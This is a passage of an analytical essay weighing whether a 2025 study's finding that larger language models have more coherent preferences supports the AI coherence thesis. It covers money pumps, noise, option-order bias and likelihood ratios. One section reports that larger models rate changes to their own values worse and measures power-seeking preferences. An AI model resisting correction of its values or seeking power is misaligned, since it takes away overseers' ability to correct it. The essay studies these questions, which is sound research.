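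Grace has two answers. First, Shah showed only that coherence doesn't rule out any behavior, and coherence can still make some behaviors much more likely than others. Second, whether a creature is coherent depends on what it really wants, so inventing a utility function that fits its behavior doesn't show that it is coherent. She imagines two couples sitting in parked cars. One couple is happy there. In the other car, one person wants to climb a mountain, the other wants to swim in the sea, and neither will give in. The cars look the same from outside, but the second couple has a reason to change something and will probably end up driving off.

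Similarly, Grace expects pressure toward coherence to act on whatever internal conflicts a system has. She thinks AI systems with anything like preferences will probably start out caring about ordinary things such as money, points and clicks, so removing the conflicts is unlikely to make them prefer one exact sequence of twitches.

Her answer works quite well for the model that always says "A". People ask chatbots to choose between restaurants, job offers and drafts of an email, and a chatbot that favors whichever option they mention first is less useful. Raters would tend to mark it down, so training would weaken the habit and the model's measured confidence would go up. This is probably the best case for the claim that training penalizes incoherence. But it gives only the direction of the change, and it depends mainly on people wanting useful answers.

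In the comments on Grace's essay, Ngo wrote that the main thing missing was a better definition of "maximize expected utility", rather than a stronger probabilistic argument that advanced AI will do it. Shah had shown that the most straightforward meaning of the phrase applies to any agent. Without a better one, it is hard to know what the pressure is supposed to push agents toward.

### What training punishes

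A later critic of Shah's essay argued that its objection misses how the coherence argument is meant to work in practice. The critic reasoned that reinforcement learning that scores a system on its results will penalize both strategies that go in circles and a preference for going in circles, so agents with unusual preferences over histories aren't a practical concern.

One reply to this argument is that something must first make a system care about outcomes, and only then does it follow that a very competent system won't waste its efforts. According to the same reply, developers are already training models to care about outcomes, especially through reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a computer can check. But that is a fact about how developers train models, and it can't be derived from a money-pump argument.

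Training only partly penalized incoherent preferences in the chat models of 2023 and 2024. Most of their training consisted of predicting text. People contradict each other and themselves, and a model predicts their writing better if it reproduces the contradictions. In the next stage, human raters or a model imitating them judged the answers. Suppose a model tells one user that a kayak is a better gift than a horse, another that a horse is better than a mug, and a third that a mug is better than a kayak. Three raters each see one answer, find it reasonable and approve it. The model's preferences form a cycle, but the raters don't penalize it because none of them sees all three answers.

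Training on checkable problems is different because it can reward consistency. A model that keeps writing, deleting and rewriting the same piece of code will run out of time. Developers relied on such training much less for most of the models in the study than they do now. Even where they used it, the easiest fix may have been narrow, because a model can learn to stop undoing its own edits without becoming more consistent in its preferences about unrelated things, such as kayaks.

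### Saying and doing

Jan Betley, an AI safety researcher, objected that the 2025 study tests stated preferences rather than revealed ones. The objection is serious, because a money pump works only on agents that act on their preferences.

The best reply to Betley's objection is that the largest models, when asked open-ended questions, usually named the option that their A/B choices had ranked highest. Mazeika and colleagues conclude that models increasingly use their utilities to guide decisions, even in "real-world-style scenarios." But the objection still holds, because naming an option, such as a painting, is still talk.

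Another result in the study suggests that a model's stated preferences can depend on how it is asked. Mazeika and colleagues calculate from GPT-4o's choices between pairs of outcomes that it would trade roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life. They add that the same model may deny favoring one country's people if asked directly. If so, at least one of the two answers is a poor guide to what GPT-4o would do with real lives at stake, and perhaps both are. Mazeika and colleagues also find that larger models are more opposed to having their values changed, but they don't take this to mean that current models actively resist such changes.

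A direct test would be to give a model a budget, charge it for each swap, and check whether it pays for a series of swaps that leaves it with what it had at the start. If weak models did this and strong ones didn't, the results would show the trend that the money pump argument is about.

### Which systems was the thesis about?

People who take the coherence thesis seriously disagree about which systems it covers. This disagreement came out in a later online discussion, which began when the pseudonymous writer 1a3orn questioned whether making AI systems highly capable will inevitably make them highly coherent.

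1a3orn argued that people do very different things to gain power than to become more coherent. Someone who wants more power to act in the world might earn money, befriend powerful people or take a course. Someone who wants to be more coherent might go on a long walk to think about what they've really wanted over the years, or take psychedelic mushrooms. Some of these activities seem to get in each other's way. Coherence requires knowing and changing oneself, while capability mostly requires knowledge of the world, and any real mind has limited computation to divide between them. 1a3orn also thought that both humans and language models learn to act through a huge tangle of habits long before they can examine those habits. 1a3orn would have given more weight to an abstract argument that experiments had tied to real minds, but knew of no such argument, even though the discussion took place after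 the 2025 study came out.

By "coherent", 1a3orn meant having no conflicting drives and acting for the same purposes at all times, which requires much more than a consistent ranking of 500 outcomes. Another commenter meant only that an agent doesn't undermine its own efforts, however varied its wants are. A third, who studies whether models can keep secrets, suggested measuring how hard it is to extract a fact that a model has learned to deny knowing, and saw no reason for smarter models to do much better at this. *Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case* criticizes the definition used by Hägele and colleagues, by which a rock, or a broken model that gives the same answer to every question, is extremely coherent. Whether coherence rises with capability could easily depend on which definition is used.

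One participant didn't think anyone really expected the claims about coherence to apply, at least noticeably or consistently, until AI was roughly as capable as humans. On this view, a flat line in the 2025 plots wouldn't have counted against the thesis, so the rising line is only weak evidence for it. The rise even fits this view slightly badly, because the study found it among models far below human level, including some with only a few billion parameters. Either the effect began earlier than expected or something else caused the trend. The coherence arguments are about agents that do things, and GPT-4o couldn't have done a person's job for a week without help, even though it was close to human level on tests of knowledge.

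Thane Ruthenis offered a different view: "Coherency isn't demanded by minds, it's demanded by tasks." A complicated task takes many actions, perhaps in several fields and over a long time, and whatever completes it has to aim all those actions at the same result. Ruthenis pointed out that AI companies are working hard on systems that can handle longer tasks, so they are pursuing this kind of coherence even if they don't call it that. 1a3orn mostly agreed, but stressed that a process can be coherent without the mind inside it becoming coherent. A model could work steadily on a program for hours in one conversation and pursue the opposite aim in the next if its instructions changed.

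Ruthenis also argued that a highly capable mind would make itself coherent, because its parts that plan ahead would gain control over the parts that don't. 1a3orn replied that training data and the environment usually shape a mind more than its own parts do. These outside influences might even favor short-term habits, for instance if people distrust anyone who pursues a long-term goal without limits.

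If Ruthenis is right about tasks, the thesis should predict how long a model can keep working toward one result. It implies much less about the questions in the 2025 study, because a model chooses between a kayak and a horse by answering with one letter, and no later step depends on that choice. A model could become much better at long projects without its answers to such questions becoming more coherent, and this would not count against Ruthenis's argument.

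## Would the trend have been expected without the coherence thesis?

Much of the trend was predictable without the coherence thesis. Larger models might be more consistent about everything, including questions that have nothing to do with preferences. They might also be better at reproducing the preferences of the people who wrote their training data, which are fairly orderly. Or the preferences might belong to the helpful assistant that developers train every chat model to play, and small models might play it too poorly for a questionnaire to detect them. All of these explanations could be true along with the coherence thesis, but the more of the trend they account for, the less the trend supports the thesis.

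### Consistent about everything

A language model may give Edinburgh as the place where the painter Anne Redpath "passed away" but London as the place where her "life ended". *The Effect of Scaling, Retrieval Augmentation and Form on the Factual Consistency* (Hagström, Saynova and colleagues, 2023) measured how often such rephrasing changes the answers of Meta's early LLaMA models, using several phrasings of each of 21,830 facts. Two phrasings of the same fact got the same answer 67% of the time from the 7-billion-parameter model and 71% of the time from the 65-billion-parameter model, a gain of about one percentage point for each doubling in size.

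*Language Model Alignment in Multilingual Trolley Problems* (2024) reports a similar difference on moral questions. The 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 was more consistent across five paraphrases of the same dilemma than the 8-billion-parameter version.

Consistency doesn't always rise with capability. *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* (2025) reports a strong correlation (0.79) between accuracy and consistency across paraphrases in models with 16 to 150 billion parameters. Among models with up to 15 billion, the less capable ones tend to be more consistent, although they are often wrong. At least 18 of the 33 models that Mazeika and colleagues list are in that smaller range. The two results may be compatible, because a weak model that gives the same wrong letter to every paraphrase looks consistent on a benchmark, while Mazeika and colleagues' averaging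 over option order would make it look indifferent. Still, the claim that larger models are more consistent is a rough generalization, and even good models are far from fully consistent. When Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Same Question, Different Answers*, removed the randomness from 13 models' answers, up to 47% of the sets of equivalent questions still got conflicting answers.

### How noise makes cycles

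If larger models are steadier, preference cycles should become rarer even if the preferences themselves never change. Suppose a model always ranks a kayak above a horse and a horse above a mug, but each comparison it reports has a probability *e* of coming out the wrong way round, independently of the others. Its answers can form a cycle in two ways:

Only kayak against mug is wrong: (1 − e)² × e

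Only kayak against mug is right: e² × (1 − e)

Added together, these give

e(1 − e) × [(1 − e) + e] = e(1 − e)

If the model's ranking stays the same and only its error rate changes, the share of triads that are cycles falls from 25% at an error rate of 0.5, where the model chooses at random, to 16% at 0.2 and about 1% at 0.01. Mazeika and colleagues report that last figure for the largest models.

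Asking each question 20 times makes the drop steeper, so a modest gain in steadiness can look like a large gain in transitivity. Suppose the majority of the 20 answers decides each comparison, with ties broken at random. A model that picks its preferred outcome in 60% of single answers gets about 19% of comparisons wrong, and 15% of its triads are cycles. If it picks the preferred outcome 70% of the time, only about 3% of comparisons are wrong and 3% of triads are cycles.

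The formula overstates how many cycles a real model should have. GPT-4o's fitted utilities mispredict 8% of held-out pairs. An error rate of 8% on every pair would produce cycles in 7.4% of triads, but the reported rate is at most 2.5%. Errors are most common between outcomes that are close in value, and those errors usually don't create cycles. A model that mistakenly ranks the horse above the kayak, but still ranks both above the mug, has a different ranking and no cycle. A single error creates a cycle only if it reverses the best and worst of the three, which are the hardest two to confuse.

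Less noise would raise confidence and improve the fit of the utilities. It would also help explain why larger models' free answers more often match their top-ranked option, since both the free answers and the measured preferences would be closer to the same underlying ranking.

A defender of the coherence thesis can fairly reply that less noise is more coherence. A trader can take money from someone whose choices waver, as well as from someone whose preferences form a settled cycle, so the pressures that Omohundro and Grace describe should reduce wavering too. But this makes the thesis only one possible reason why noise falls. Larger LLaMA models also waver less about where Anne Redpath died, though nobody was taking money from them for wavering about that.

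### What noise leaves unexplained

The lottery results are harder to explain this way. In the earlier example, $100 has a utility of 0.8 and $0 has a utility of −0.4, so a coin flip between them should be worth 0.2. A model that valued every gamble at its best prize would put the coin flip at 0.8, an error of 0.6 however consistently it answered. A model that ignored the odds and valued every gamble halfway between its prizes would be right about the coin flip, but it would also value a 90% chance of $100 at 0.2, when the correct value is 0.68. Either model could still have a perfect ranking with no cycles.

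Less noise lowers the lottery error only up to a point, after which the remaining error comes from the rule the model follows. For the error to keep falling past that point, larger models must follow rules closer to expected utility.

One reason larger models might have more coherent preferences is that they understand odds better. A model that can't tell a 90% chance from a 10% chance can't weight prizes by their probability. The implicit lotteries and scenarios like Bob's promotion also require knowledge of the world, so a correlation with MMLU scores is not surprising.

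Many people who understand the odds still make choices that violate expected utility, as in Allais's puzzle. If language models only imitated people, they should learn these violations too, and the lottery error should stop falling at a human level. The lottery results are therefore the part of the trend that leaves the most room for the coherence thesis. But the training data also contain many textbooks that explain how to calculate an expected value, and a model could be imitating those.

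### Preferences borrowed from people

Mazeika and colleagues found that models' utilities become more alike as the models become more capable, which they call *utility convergence*. They measured the similarity between the lists of 500 utilities for every pair of models. They also compared each model with the four closest to it in MMLU score, and the differences within these groups shrank as scores rose. They suspect that training on overlapping data causes the convergence.

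The money pump argument gives no reason to expect different models to converge on similar preferences. A model that preferred an asteroid strike to a fall in poverty could be as coherent as one that preferred the reverse. If models became coherent only because incoherent preferences are wasteful, each could settle on a different ranking. Human writing, the source the models share, explains the convergence much more naturally.

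People often disagree about which of two options is better, but mostly when the options are close in value. Hardly anyone would rather have $10 than $500,000. In *Do LLMs have Consistent Values?*, Rozen, Bezalel and colleagues (2024) gave six models a questionnaire that psychologists use to measure 19 basic values. Each of its 57 items describes a person, such as one who thinks it important to care for those close to them, and asks how similar the respondent is. Among 53,472 people in 49 cultural groups, the ranking of these values was much the same everywhere, with caring for others near the top and dominating them near the bottom. For many combinations of model and prompt, the model's ranking correlated above 0.8 with the human one. A model that had absorbed this shared ranking would look fairly coherent before anyone trained it to avoid waste.

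Even convergence might be partly a matter of noise. If two models have true utilities with correlation ρ, but only a share r₁ and r₂ of the variation in their measured utilities is real, the correlation between the measurements will be about

ρ × √(r₁ × r₂)

Suppose every pair of models has a true correlation of 0.9. If 40% of the measured variation in each model is real and the rest is noise, the measured correlation will be only 0.36. If 95% is real, it will be 0.86. Small models could therefore already share the large models' values but give noisier answers.

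Choices about time are a better way to separate imitation from coherence, because people are a standard example of incoherence there. A coherent agent can discount the future exponentially, by the same percentage for every month of delay. People tend to discount it *hyperbolically*, which means steeply at first and then more gently. Suppose someone values an amount of money that arrives in n months at

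amount / (1 + 0.2n)

She prefers $1,000 now to $1,100 in a month because she values the later payment at only $917. Asked about the same choice a year ahead, she prefers to wait, because she values $1,100 in 13 months at $306 and $1,000 in 12 months at $294. When the year is up, she will change her mind. Someone could charge her a penny to choose the later payment and another to switch back, as in Yudkowsky's example.

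Mazeika and colleagues asked models to choose between $1,000 now and amounts from $500 to $30,000 after delays of up to five years. As MMLU scores rose, hyperbolic curves fitted the answers better and exponential curves fitted them worse, so in this test the more capable models looked more like people and less like textbook rational agents. However, the researchers left out models whose answers didn't form a consistent curve, and they didn't test whether a model's choices changed as time passed. Hyperbolic discounting can also be reasonable for someone unsure whether the later payment will ever come. Still, the result is in the direction we would expect if models imitate people, and if anything the opposite of what the coherence thesis predicts.

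Imitation of human writing explains choices under risk less well, because in one experiment a model came closer to expected utility than people did. *The Emergence of Economic Rationality of GPT* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2023) estimated how much weight GPT-3.5 Turbo, the model behind the early ChatGPT, gave to the better of two equally likely outcomes. Expected utility requires a weight of 0.5. The model's weight was 0.508, and the human subjects' was 0.618.

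### Is it the assistant talking?

In an online discussion of the 2025 study, one commenter suggested that even small models might represent the preferences of an assistant character. Larger models might seem more coherent only because the questionnaire, which produces mostly noise on small models, works better on them.

In *Are Large Language Models Consistent over Value-laden Questions?*, Moore, Deshpande and Yang (2024) didn't test how consistency changes with scale because the smaller models had trouble formatting their answers. Most of the small models they tried also favored options based on the order in which the options appeared. If a model can't give usable answers to a questionnaire, a low coherence score may be weak evidence about its values.

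The content of the answers also suggests that the models are responding as an assistant would. *Large Language Model Psychometrics* (2025), a review of such questionnaires, describes a "superficially coherent prosocial profile" in which models favor benevolence and security and reject power and achievement. It adds that these answers often differ from the values models show in open-ended conversations. Mazeika and colleagues similarly found that larger models were more averse to outcomes that would give them coercive power, though their attitude toward other kinds of power did not change with scale. Developers want an assistant to have roughly those attitudes.

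If the coherence came from the assistant character, training a model to play that character should make it more coherent. Moore and colleagues found mostly the reverse. They asked models several related questions on each of many topics, such as euthanasia, and measured how much the answers differed, on a scale from 0 (most consistent) to about 0.46. On US topics, the chat version of Llama 3 averaged 0.19, while the base version, which Meta had trained only to predict text, averaged 0.12. However, their measure compares the probabilities a model gives to each answer, so a model that gave "yes" and "no" equal chances on every question would score a perfect 0. The 2025 method would count that model as indifferent. Testing base models with the 2025 method would be better evidence, but Mazeika and colleagues list only chat models.

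Rozen and colleagues' results also complicate the idea of a single assistant with clear values. In people, certain values go together. Someone who cares a lot about independence, for example, usually cares more about novelty and less about conformity. With a plain prompt, the models reproduced this pattern poorly, partly because a model's answers sometimes varied too little between runs to show correlations. When the prompt told them to answer as a person with a particular value, such as obeying all rules and laws, they reproduced it well. GPT-4's distance from the human pattern fell from 0.92 to 0.23, and Google's Gemini Pro's fell from 0.87 to 0.11. Rozen and colleagues concluded that a language model isn't an individual with coherent priorities, although it can play many individuals who have them. Under the plain prompt, the commercial models also did worse than the much smaller Llama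 3.1 8B, so size had no clear benefit.

Another participant in the online discussion thought the linear probes refuted the commenter's suggestion, because they also predicted choices better in larger models. A skeptic replied that a larger model offers more probes to pick the best from, so the result would count as evidence only if probes for preferences improved faster with scale than probes for other things. The defender of the probes saw no reason to require this, since people generally think larger models represent everything better, and that should include values.

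That defense gives up the main point, because if values become easier to read from a model's activations only because everything does, the probes support general improvement and not a special tendency toward coherence. The probes also share the questionnaire's weakness, since no probe can predict the noise in a small model's choices. A better test would be to train a probe on the small model's activations to predict the large model's utilities. If it worked nearly as well as a probe on the large model, the small model would already have had the preferences and only been bad at reporting them.

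### What people could have known by February 2025

Chen and colleagues showed in 2023 that a chat model could make almost perfectly consistent choices. They asked GPT-3.5 Turbo 25 times in a row to divide 100 points between two goods at varying prices. In the four versions of the task, the goods were two risky investments, money now and money later, money for itself and money for someone else, or meat and tomatoes. They ran each version 100 times, for a total of 10,000 decisions.

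Such choices can contradict each other. Someone who buys one basket when she could have afforded another shows that she likes the first at least as much, and a chain of these comparisons may form a cycle. The standard score is 1 if there are no contradictions, and 0.95 if explaining her choices requires assuming that she wastes up to 5% of her budget. GPT-3.5 Turbo averaged between 0.997 and 0.999 in the four versions, compared with 0.963 to 0.985 for human subjects. Random choices wouldn't have produced these scores, because 99.9% of simulated random choosers contradicted themselves.

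The model's consistency depended heavily on how the choices were presented. When Chen and colleagues quoted the same prices as points per unit instead of units per point, its average score for dividing money with another person fell from 0.997 to 0.698. When they offered 11 fixed options instead of a free division, its average score for food fell from 0.999 to 0.780. People also did worse in some of the altered versions, but the model's scores dropped further. The experiment tested only one model, so it couldn't show a trend.

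Raman, Amouyal and colleagues (2024), in *STEER*, came closest to publishing one. They tested 14 models on 49 elements of economic rationality, including transitive preferences, transitive preferences among lotteries, and picking the option with the highest expected utility. Scores closely followed the number of parameters. GPT-4 Turbo answered 64% of the questions correctly, the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 answered 42%, and the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 answered 9%. Models with fewer than 40 billion parameters didn't reliably beat random guessing. (A score as low as 9% on multiple-choice questions suggests that the smallest models often failed to give a usable answer at all.)

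However, their questions have correct answers, so a model can know which gamble has the higher expected value without valuing gambles that way itself. The overall scores also cover arithmetic, auctions and game theory. Mazeika and colleagues cite this work, along with that of Moore and Rozen, and object that it treats preferences like "isolated quiz answers" instead of parts of a system. The objection is reasonable, but larger models' better scores on expected-utility questions still strongly suggest how they will answer when asked what they prefer.

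Moore and colleagues had also found that models with at least 34 billion parameters were about as consistent as people, or more so, on 8,000 questions about values. So by February 2025 it was already known that good chat models could be consistent, and nearly established that larger ones did better on tests of rationality. The 2025 study was new in comparing many models' own preferences among hundreds of unrelated outcomes, and above all in using lotteries.

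The coherence thesis is much older than these studies and was developed without them, so the trend is still use-novel for Omohundro's and Yudkowsky's versions. But the studies gave people who didn't believe the thesis more reason to expect the trend, which lowers the likelihood ratio.

### Two opponents, two likelihood ratios

How much the trend supports the thesis depends on which rival hypothesis the thesis is compared with. The numbers below are only illustrative. If each of the four extra premises again has a 70% chance of being true, the thesis guarantees a rise in coherence with a probability of 0.24. Otherwise, coherence may still rise for some other reason.

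First take an opponent who thinks that larger models are more consistent about everything and would have given a rise a 90% chance. A believer in the thesis can accept all of that too, so the believer's probability is

0.24 × 1 + 0.76 × 0.9 = 0.92

The likelihood ratio is 0.92 / 0.9, or about 1.03. Someone who thought the thesis had an even chance of being true would now give it 50.7%.

An opponent who shares Sohl-Dickstein's expectation that smarter systems are less coherent might have given a rise a 20% chance. Against this opponent, the believer doesn't need to assume anything about general consistency. If the believer gives a rise an even chance when the premises fail, the believer's overall probability of a rise is 0.62, and the likelihood ratio is 0.62 / 0.2, or 3.1. If these were the only two views and started out equally likely, the thesis would now have a probability of 76%.

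But the trend favors the first opponent, the expectation that larger models are steadier, over the second, the expectation that coherence would fall, by an even larger ratio of 0.9 / 0.2, or 4.5. The trend is a real problem for anyone who expected coherence to fall, but it supports the first opponent at least as much as it supports the thesis. Sohl-Dickstein also made his forecast before the studies of GPT-3.5 Turbo and of economic rationality came out. Someone who had read those studies by early 2025 should already have moved some way toward the first opponent.

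The lottery results need a separate calculation because steadier answers alone don't explain them. Suppose the first opponent expected larger models to understand odds better, and so would have put the chance of the lottery error falling at 70%. The believer's probability is then 0.24 + 0.76 × 0.7, or 0.77, and the ratio of the believer's probability to the opponent's is 1.1.

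## Were the analysis and its interpretation fitted to the thesis?

The likelihood ratios calculated above depend on the assumption that the researchers would have reported a flat or falling trend if they had found one. Someone who doubts this could object that Mazeika and colleagues analyzed the answers in a way that makes language models look coherent, or, separately, that people said the coherence thesis predicted the trend only once they knew about it. There is little evidence for the first objection. The most disputed choice, averaging over the order of the options, was sensible and in place from the start, and the study reports several results that don't fit the thesis. It is unclear who the second objection applies to, because the researchers never claimed that the thesis had predicted their result.

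### Which option comes first?

Order averaging makes a model that always answers "A" look exactly indifferent. Most models are less extreme, with some bias toward a letter and some preference between the outcomes. Suppose a model's bias toward "A" counts for 2 on the scale of the Thurstonian formula and its preference for the kayak counts for 0.3. The probability that it chooses the kayak is then

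Kayak listed first: Φ(0.3 + 2) = 0.99

Kayak listed second: Φ(0.3 − 2) = 0.04

Average: 0.52

If the preference counts for 3 instead of 0.3, the two probabilities are 1.00 and 0.84, and the average is 0.92. Someone who asked only with the kayak first would see it win almost every time whether the preference counted for 3 or 0.3, and couldn't tell a strong preference from a habit.

Soon after the study came out, critics on X showed that the order of the options sometimes affected the answer more than the options themselves did. In an online discussion, one reader reported that GPT-4o mini had a strong position bias on every question they tried by hand. Some critics concluded that the preferences were weak at best, and that the study might mostly be measuring position bias.

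One defender replied that the order of the options is just another source of the fluctuation that a Thurstonian model allows for, and that the fluctuation shrinks with scale. This reply doesn't quite work, because the Thurstonian model assumes that the appeal of each outcome varies at random, whereas a bias toward "A" always runs in the same direction. The plot the defender cited also shows how much preferences differ between models, not how much a single model's preferences fluctuate.

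Mazeika and colleagues responded on February 19, 2025, a week after their first version, with an appendix arguing that order effects are how a model expresses indifference when it has to pick a letter. In their main example, GPT-4o chooses between a car and $3,000, and answers "A" whichever option comes first. In both orders, it picks the money when the amount is $10,000 and the car when it is $1,000. They also found that on pairs where a model was less than 70% confident, GPT-4o tends to answer "A", while Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet strongly favors "B".

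A plain bias toward "A" would produce the same answers. The bias would decide the question when the car and the money were close in value, and the preference would decide it when they were far apart. The example does limit how strong the bias can be. Let V be the sum of money that GPT-4o values as much as the car, and let *b* be the advantage of being listed first. If its utility for money is logarithmic, which is the curve Mazeika and colleagues fit to other quantities, the answers at $10,000 and $1,000 require

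ln(10,000 / V) > b and ln(V / 1,000) > b

Adding these gives ln 10 > 2b, so *b* is less than 1.15. Listing an option first has at most the same effect as multiplying its money by about 3.2. In this example, at least, the bias is large enough to decide close choices but doesn't override the preference.

Testing more amounts would help separate the two readings. If GPT-4o is indifferent between the car and $3,000, a somewhat larger sum should make it choose the money in both orders. If it kept answering "A" at both $2,000 and $6,000, and it prefers $6,000 to $2,000, it couldn't be indifferent in both cases. It would have either a bias or a gap in its preferences, like the woman who couldn't decide between the Fabergé egg and the wedding album. Averaging would record such a gap as indifference, making the preferences look more complete than they are.

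They also found that averaging over both orders makes the utilities fit markedly better across a wide range of models, and they call this strong evidence that order effects represent indifference. But averaging cancels a bias toward "A" whatever its cause, so the fit should improve whether or not the models are indifferent. The improvement does show that there is an orderly ranking underneath the order effects, which is all the trend requires.

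The timing also counts in the researchers' favor. The design in the February 12 version already included averaging, and experimenters who study people routinely vary the order of options for the same reason. Only the explanation in terms of indifference came after the criticism.

### A higher level or a steeper trend?

Averaging could create a trend because it affects models differently, unlike a choice that raises every model's score by the same amount. Mazeika and colleagues report that order effects become rare in larger models, so averaging changes the small models' results most.

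Averaging over both orders of each pair probably makes the fit of the utilities rise less steeply with model size. If the researchers had asked about each pair in only one randomly chosen order, a small model with a strong bias toward "A" would have looked as if it were choosing at random. Averaging recovers whatever ranking the small model has and raises its score, while GPT-4o's score has less room to rise.

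Averaging the two orders has the opposite effect on confidence. A model that always answers "A" would have a confidence of 100% if each question were asked in only one order, but with both orders it has exactly 50%, below the simulated coin-tosser's 58.7%. Much of the rise in confidence could therefore depend on averaging. Averaging is still the right choice, because the question is how decisively a model chooses between outcomes such as a kayak and a horse, and this model's answers depend only on the letter.

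The choice of outcomes could also have affected the result. The list ranges from a ceramic mug to an asteroid impact, so many comparisons are easy. If it contained 500 nearly identical mugs instead, even GPT-4o would look incoherent. Easy comparisons raise the measured coherence of any model that understands the descriptions, and larger models probably understand them better, so the list may contribute to the trend too. That would be an ordinary effect of general ability, though, and there is no sign that the researchers picked the outcomes to produce it.

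Their fitting procedure also has an optional last step that could inflate coherence. It adds the fitted utilities' confident predictions to the data as if they were the model's answers, then fits the utilities again. This can't directly inflate the accuracy scores, which the researchers calculate from real answers to held-out pairs. When they calculated how a model trades off lives or well-being, they also dropped people and groups whose points were too far from a smooth curve. That makes the published exchange rates look tidier, but it doesn't affect the coherence measures.

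### What the robustness checks can detect

The checks on wording compare a model's average utilities across languages, phrasings and labels. The agreement is strong, but the baseline is a set of random utilities, which is easy to exceed. Any respondent who dislikes asteroid impacts and likes money in both Korean and English will produce two lists of utilities that correlate well, so the checks are less sensitive to changes among outcomes of similar value. They also cover only GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, so they can't show that the trend holds when the wording changes.

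The researchers also checked whether utilities drifted over a long text. As they gradually revealed more of a software task, GPT-4o mini's average utilities for seven sampled outcomes hardly moved. A commenter had in mind a harder test, in which the model first spends thousands of words discussing the topic with a thoughtful user, or plays a different character. The study contains some evidence about characters, because the researchers had a language model answer as various American politicians by adding a sentence such as "You are Joe Biden" to the question. The simulated Bernie Sanders's utilities had a correlation of 0.98 with the simulated Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez's, but only 0.13 with the simulated Donald Trump's.

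Typing errors barely change the utilities, but one sentence about who is answering can change them drastically. This supports the idea that the measured preferences belong to the assistant character that the model plays by default, though it doesn't make that character's preferences any less coherent.

### Larger models discount the future like people

If the researchers had tuned everything to favor the thesis, they probably would not have reported that larger models discount the future hyperbolically, since hyperbolic discounting can reverse preferences as time passes. The person in the earlier example, who divides an amount arriving in *n* months by 1 + 0.2n, needs a bonus of about 6% to wait an extra month when the choice is a year away, but 20% when the choice is immediate. For any bonus between those figures, she will plan a year ahead to wait and then change her mind. Someone who discounts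 exponentially by 5% a month needs a bonus of about 5.3% at every date, so she sticks to her plan.

In the first version, the hyperbolic curve's error fell as MMLU scores rose (a correlation of −0.563), while the exponential curve's error rose (0.706). The plot of these results covered only models with MMLU scores of about 70 to 85. The NeurIPS version covers a wider range. The hyperbolic fit still improves with MMLU score (−0.576), but the correlation for the exponential curve's error is only 0.093. The text still describes exponential fits as getting worse with scale.

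Mazeika and colleagues don't treat this as evidence against coherence. They note that people discount this way too, and say larger models place "considerable weight on future value", because a hyperbolic curve eventually flattens out. But the shape of the curve doesn't determine how much the future counts. Under the rule above, a payment five years away keeps 8% of its value, compared with 55% under exponential discounting at 1% a month. A payment is worth more under the hyperbolic rule only if it is more than about 37 years away, and the study's longest delay was five years.

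The interpretation looks flexible here. If larger models had discounted more exponentially, the researchers would probably have listed that with the other signs of rationality. Instead they present discounting as one of the models' values, separately from the tests of expected utility. This is partly defensible, because a hyperbolic discounter can have complete and transitive preferences at any one moment, and the researchers only asked about choices as seen from today. But an agent that predictably reverses its plans can lose money, and according to the coherence arguments, capable agents will learn to avoid such losses.

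### Power and resistance to change

The thesis does not specify what a coherent agent wants. A model that prefers to avoid power can be as coherent as one that prefers to gain it. Omohundro's warnings also depend on the claim that almost any goal gives a capable system reasons to acquire resources and protect its goals. Mazeika and colleagues tested preferences related to this claim, with mixed results.

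*Utility Engineering* scored each outcome by how much power it would give an AI, distinguishing coercive power, which relies on physical force, from other kinds. A model's *power alignment* is the correlation between these scores and its utilities. The paper also calculated a similar score for *fitness*, meaning how much an outcome helps AIs like the model to spread.

To measure willingness to accept new values, they took pairs of outcomes and described a future in which the model's preference had flipped. If a model gives the kayak a utility of 1.0 and the mug −0.5, a future in which it prefers the mug is a reversal of size 1.5. The *corrigibility score* is the correlation between the size of the reversals and the utility the model gives those futures, so a lower score means a stronger tendency to rate larger reversals worse.

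The table gives the correlation of each measure with MMLU, along with the direction that coherence or Omohundro's claim would suggest.

| Measure | First version | NeurIPS version | Coherence suggests | Omohundro's claim suggests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error of hyperbolic discounting | −0.563 | −0.576 | Rise | Nothing |
| Error of exponential discounting | 0.706 | 0.093 | Fall | Nothing |
| Alignment with non-coercive power | 0.327 | 0.120 | Nothing | Rise |
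| Alignment with coercive power | −0.520 | −0.636 | Nothing | Rise |
| Alignment with fitness | 0.318 | 0.198 | Nothing | Possibly a rise |
| Corrigibility score | −0.640 | −0.640 | Nothing | Fall |

Only the last result clearly went the way Omohundro would have expected, and it has simpler explanations. Noise alone could produce some of the fall. Suppose every model has a true score of −0.6. If only 40% of the variation in a small model's measured utilities is real, its measured score will be about −0.24, while a large model with 95% real variation will score about −0.57. Another explanation is that a well-meaning assistant should dislike a large reversal, such as a future in which it prefers an asteroid impact to a reduction in poverty, even if it has no interest in protecting its own goals.

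Less noise strengthens both positive and negative correlations, so it should also have strengthened any measured liking for non-coercive power. Measured alignment with non-coercive power stayed roughly flat, so if anything the underlying preference may be weaker in larger models. The aversion to coercive power grew, as one would expect of models trained to be harmless assistants, although some capable models still scored high on coercive power.

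The revisions are evidence against tuning. The first version had a plot titled "General Power-Seeking Increases With Scale", based on the correlation of 0.327. With 33 independent models, that correlation has a 95% confidence interval from about −0.02 to 0.60. Mazeika and colleagues withdrew the claim a week later, writing that alignment with non-coercive power "does not increase or decrease with scale". In the detailed results, they also stopped saying that fitness alignment increases, although the claim remains in a summary in the NeurIPS version. Researchers determined to confirm the warnings about AI would have had little reason to give up either trend.

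### Who claimed it as a prediction?

In all three versions, Mazeika and colleagues introduce their main finding with the word "surprisingly". They contrast it with an existing view that AI preferences are random and meaningless, and say they are the first to establish that language models have meaningful values in the sense used in decision theory. They don't derive the trend from an argument about money pumps or wasted resources. The NeurIPS version doesn't cite Omohundro or Grace, and it cites Yudkowsky only as a co-author of a 2015 paper on corrigibility.

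The 2025 paper uses theorems only to justify measuring coherence by how well a utility function fits a model's preferences, not to predict that training will produce coherence.

The researchers had reason to be careful about claiming more. Thornley's *There are no coherence theorems* (2023), the source of the objections discussed earlier, appeared almost two years before their study. He wrote it, under the initials EJT, during a philosophy fellowship at the Center for AI Safety, where most of the researchers work. The researchers thank him for feedback on their study.

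Their surprise may be some evidence that the trend was a risky prediction in Popper's sense, since people who ignored the thesis apparently expected something else. But researchers have an incentive to present their results as surprising, and earlier experiments on consistency and economic rationality, which the paper cites, had already made the trend less surprising.

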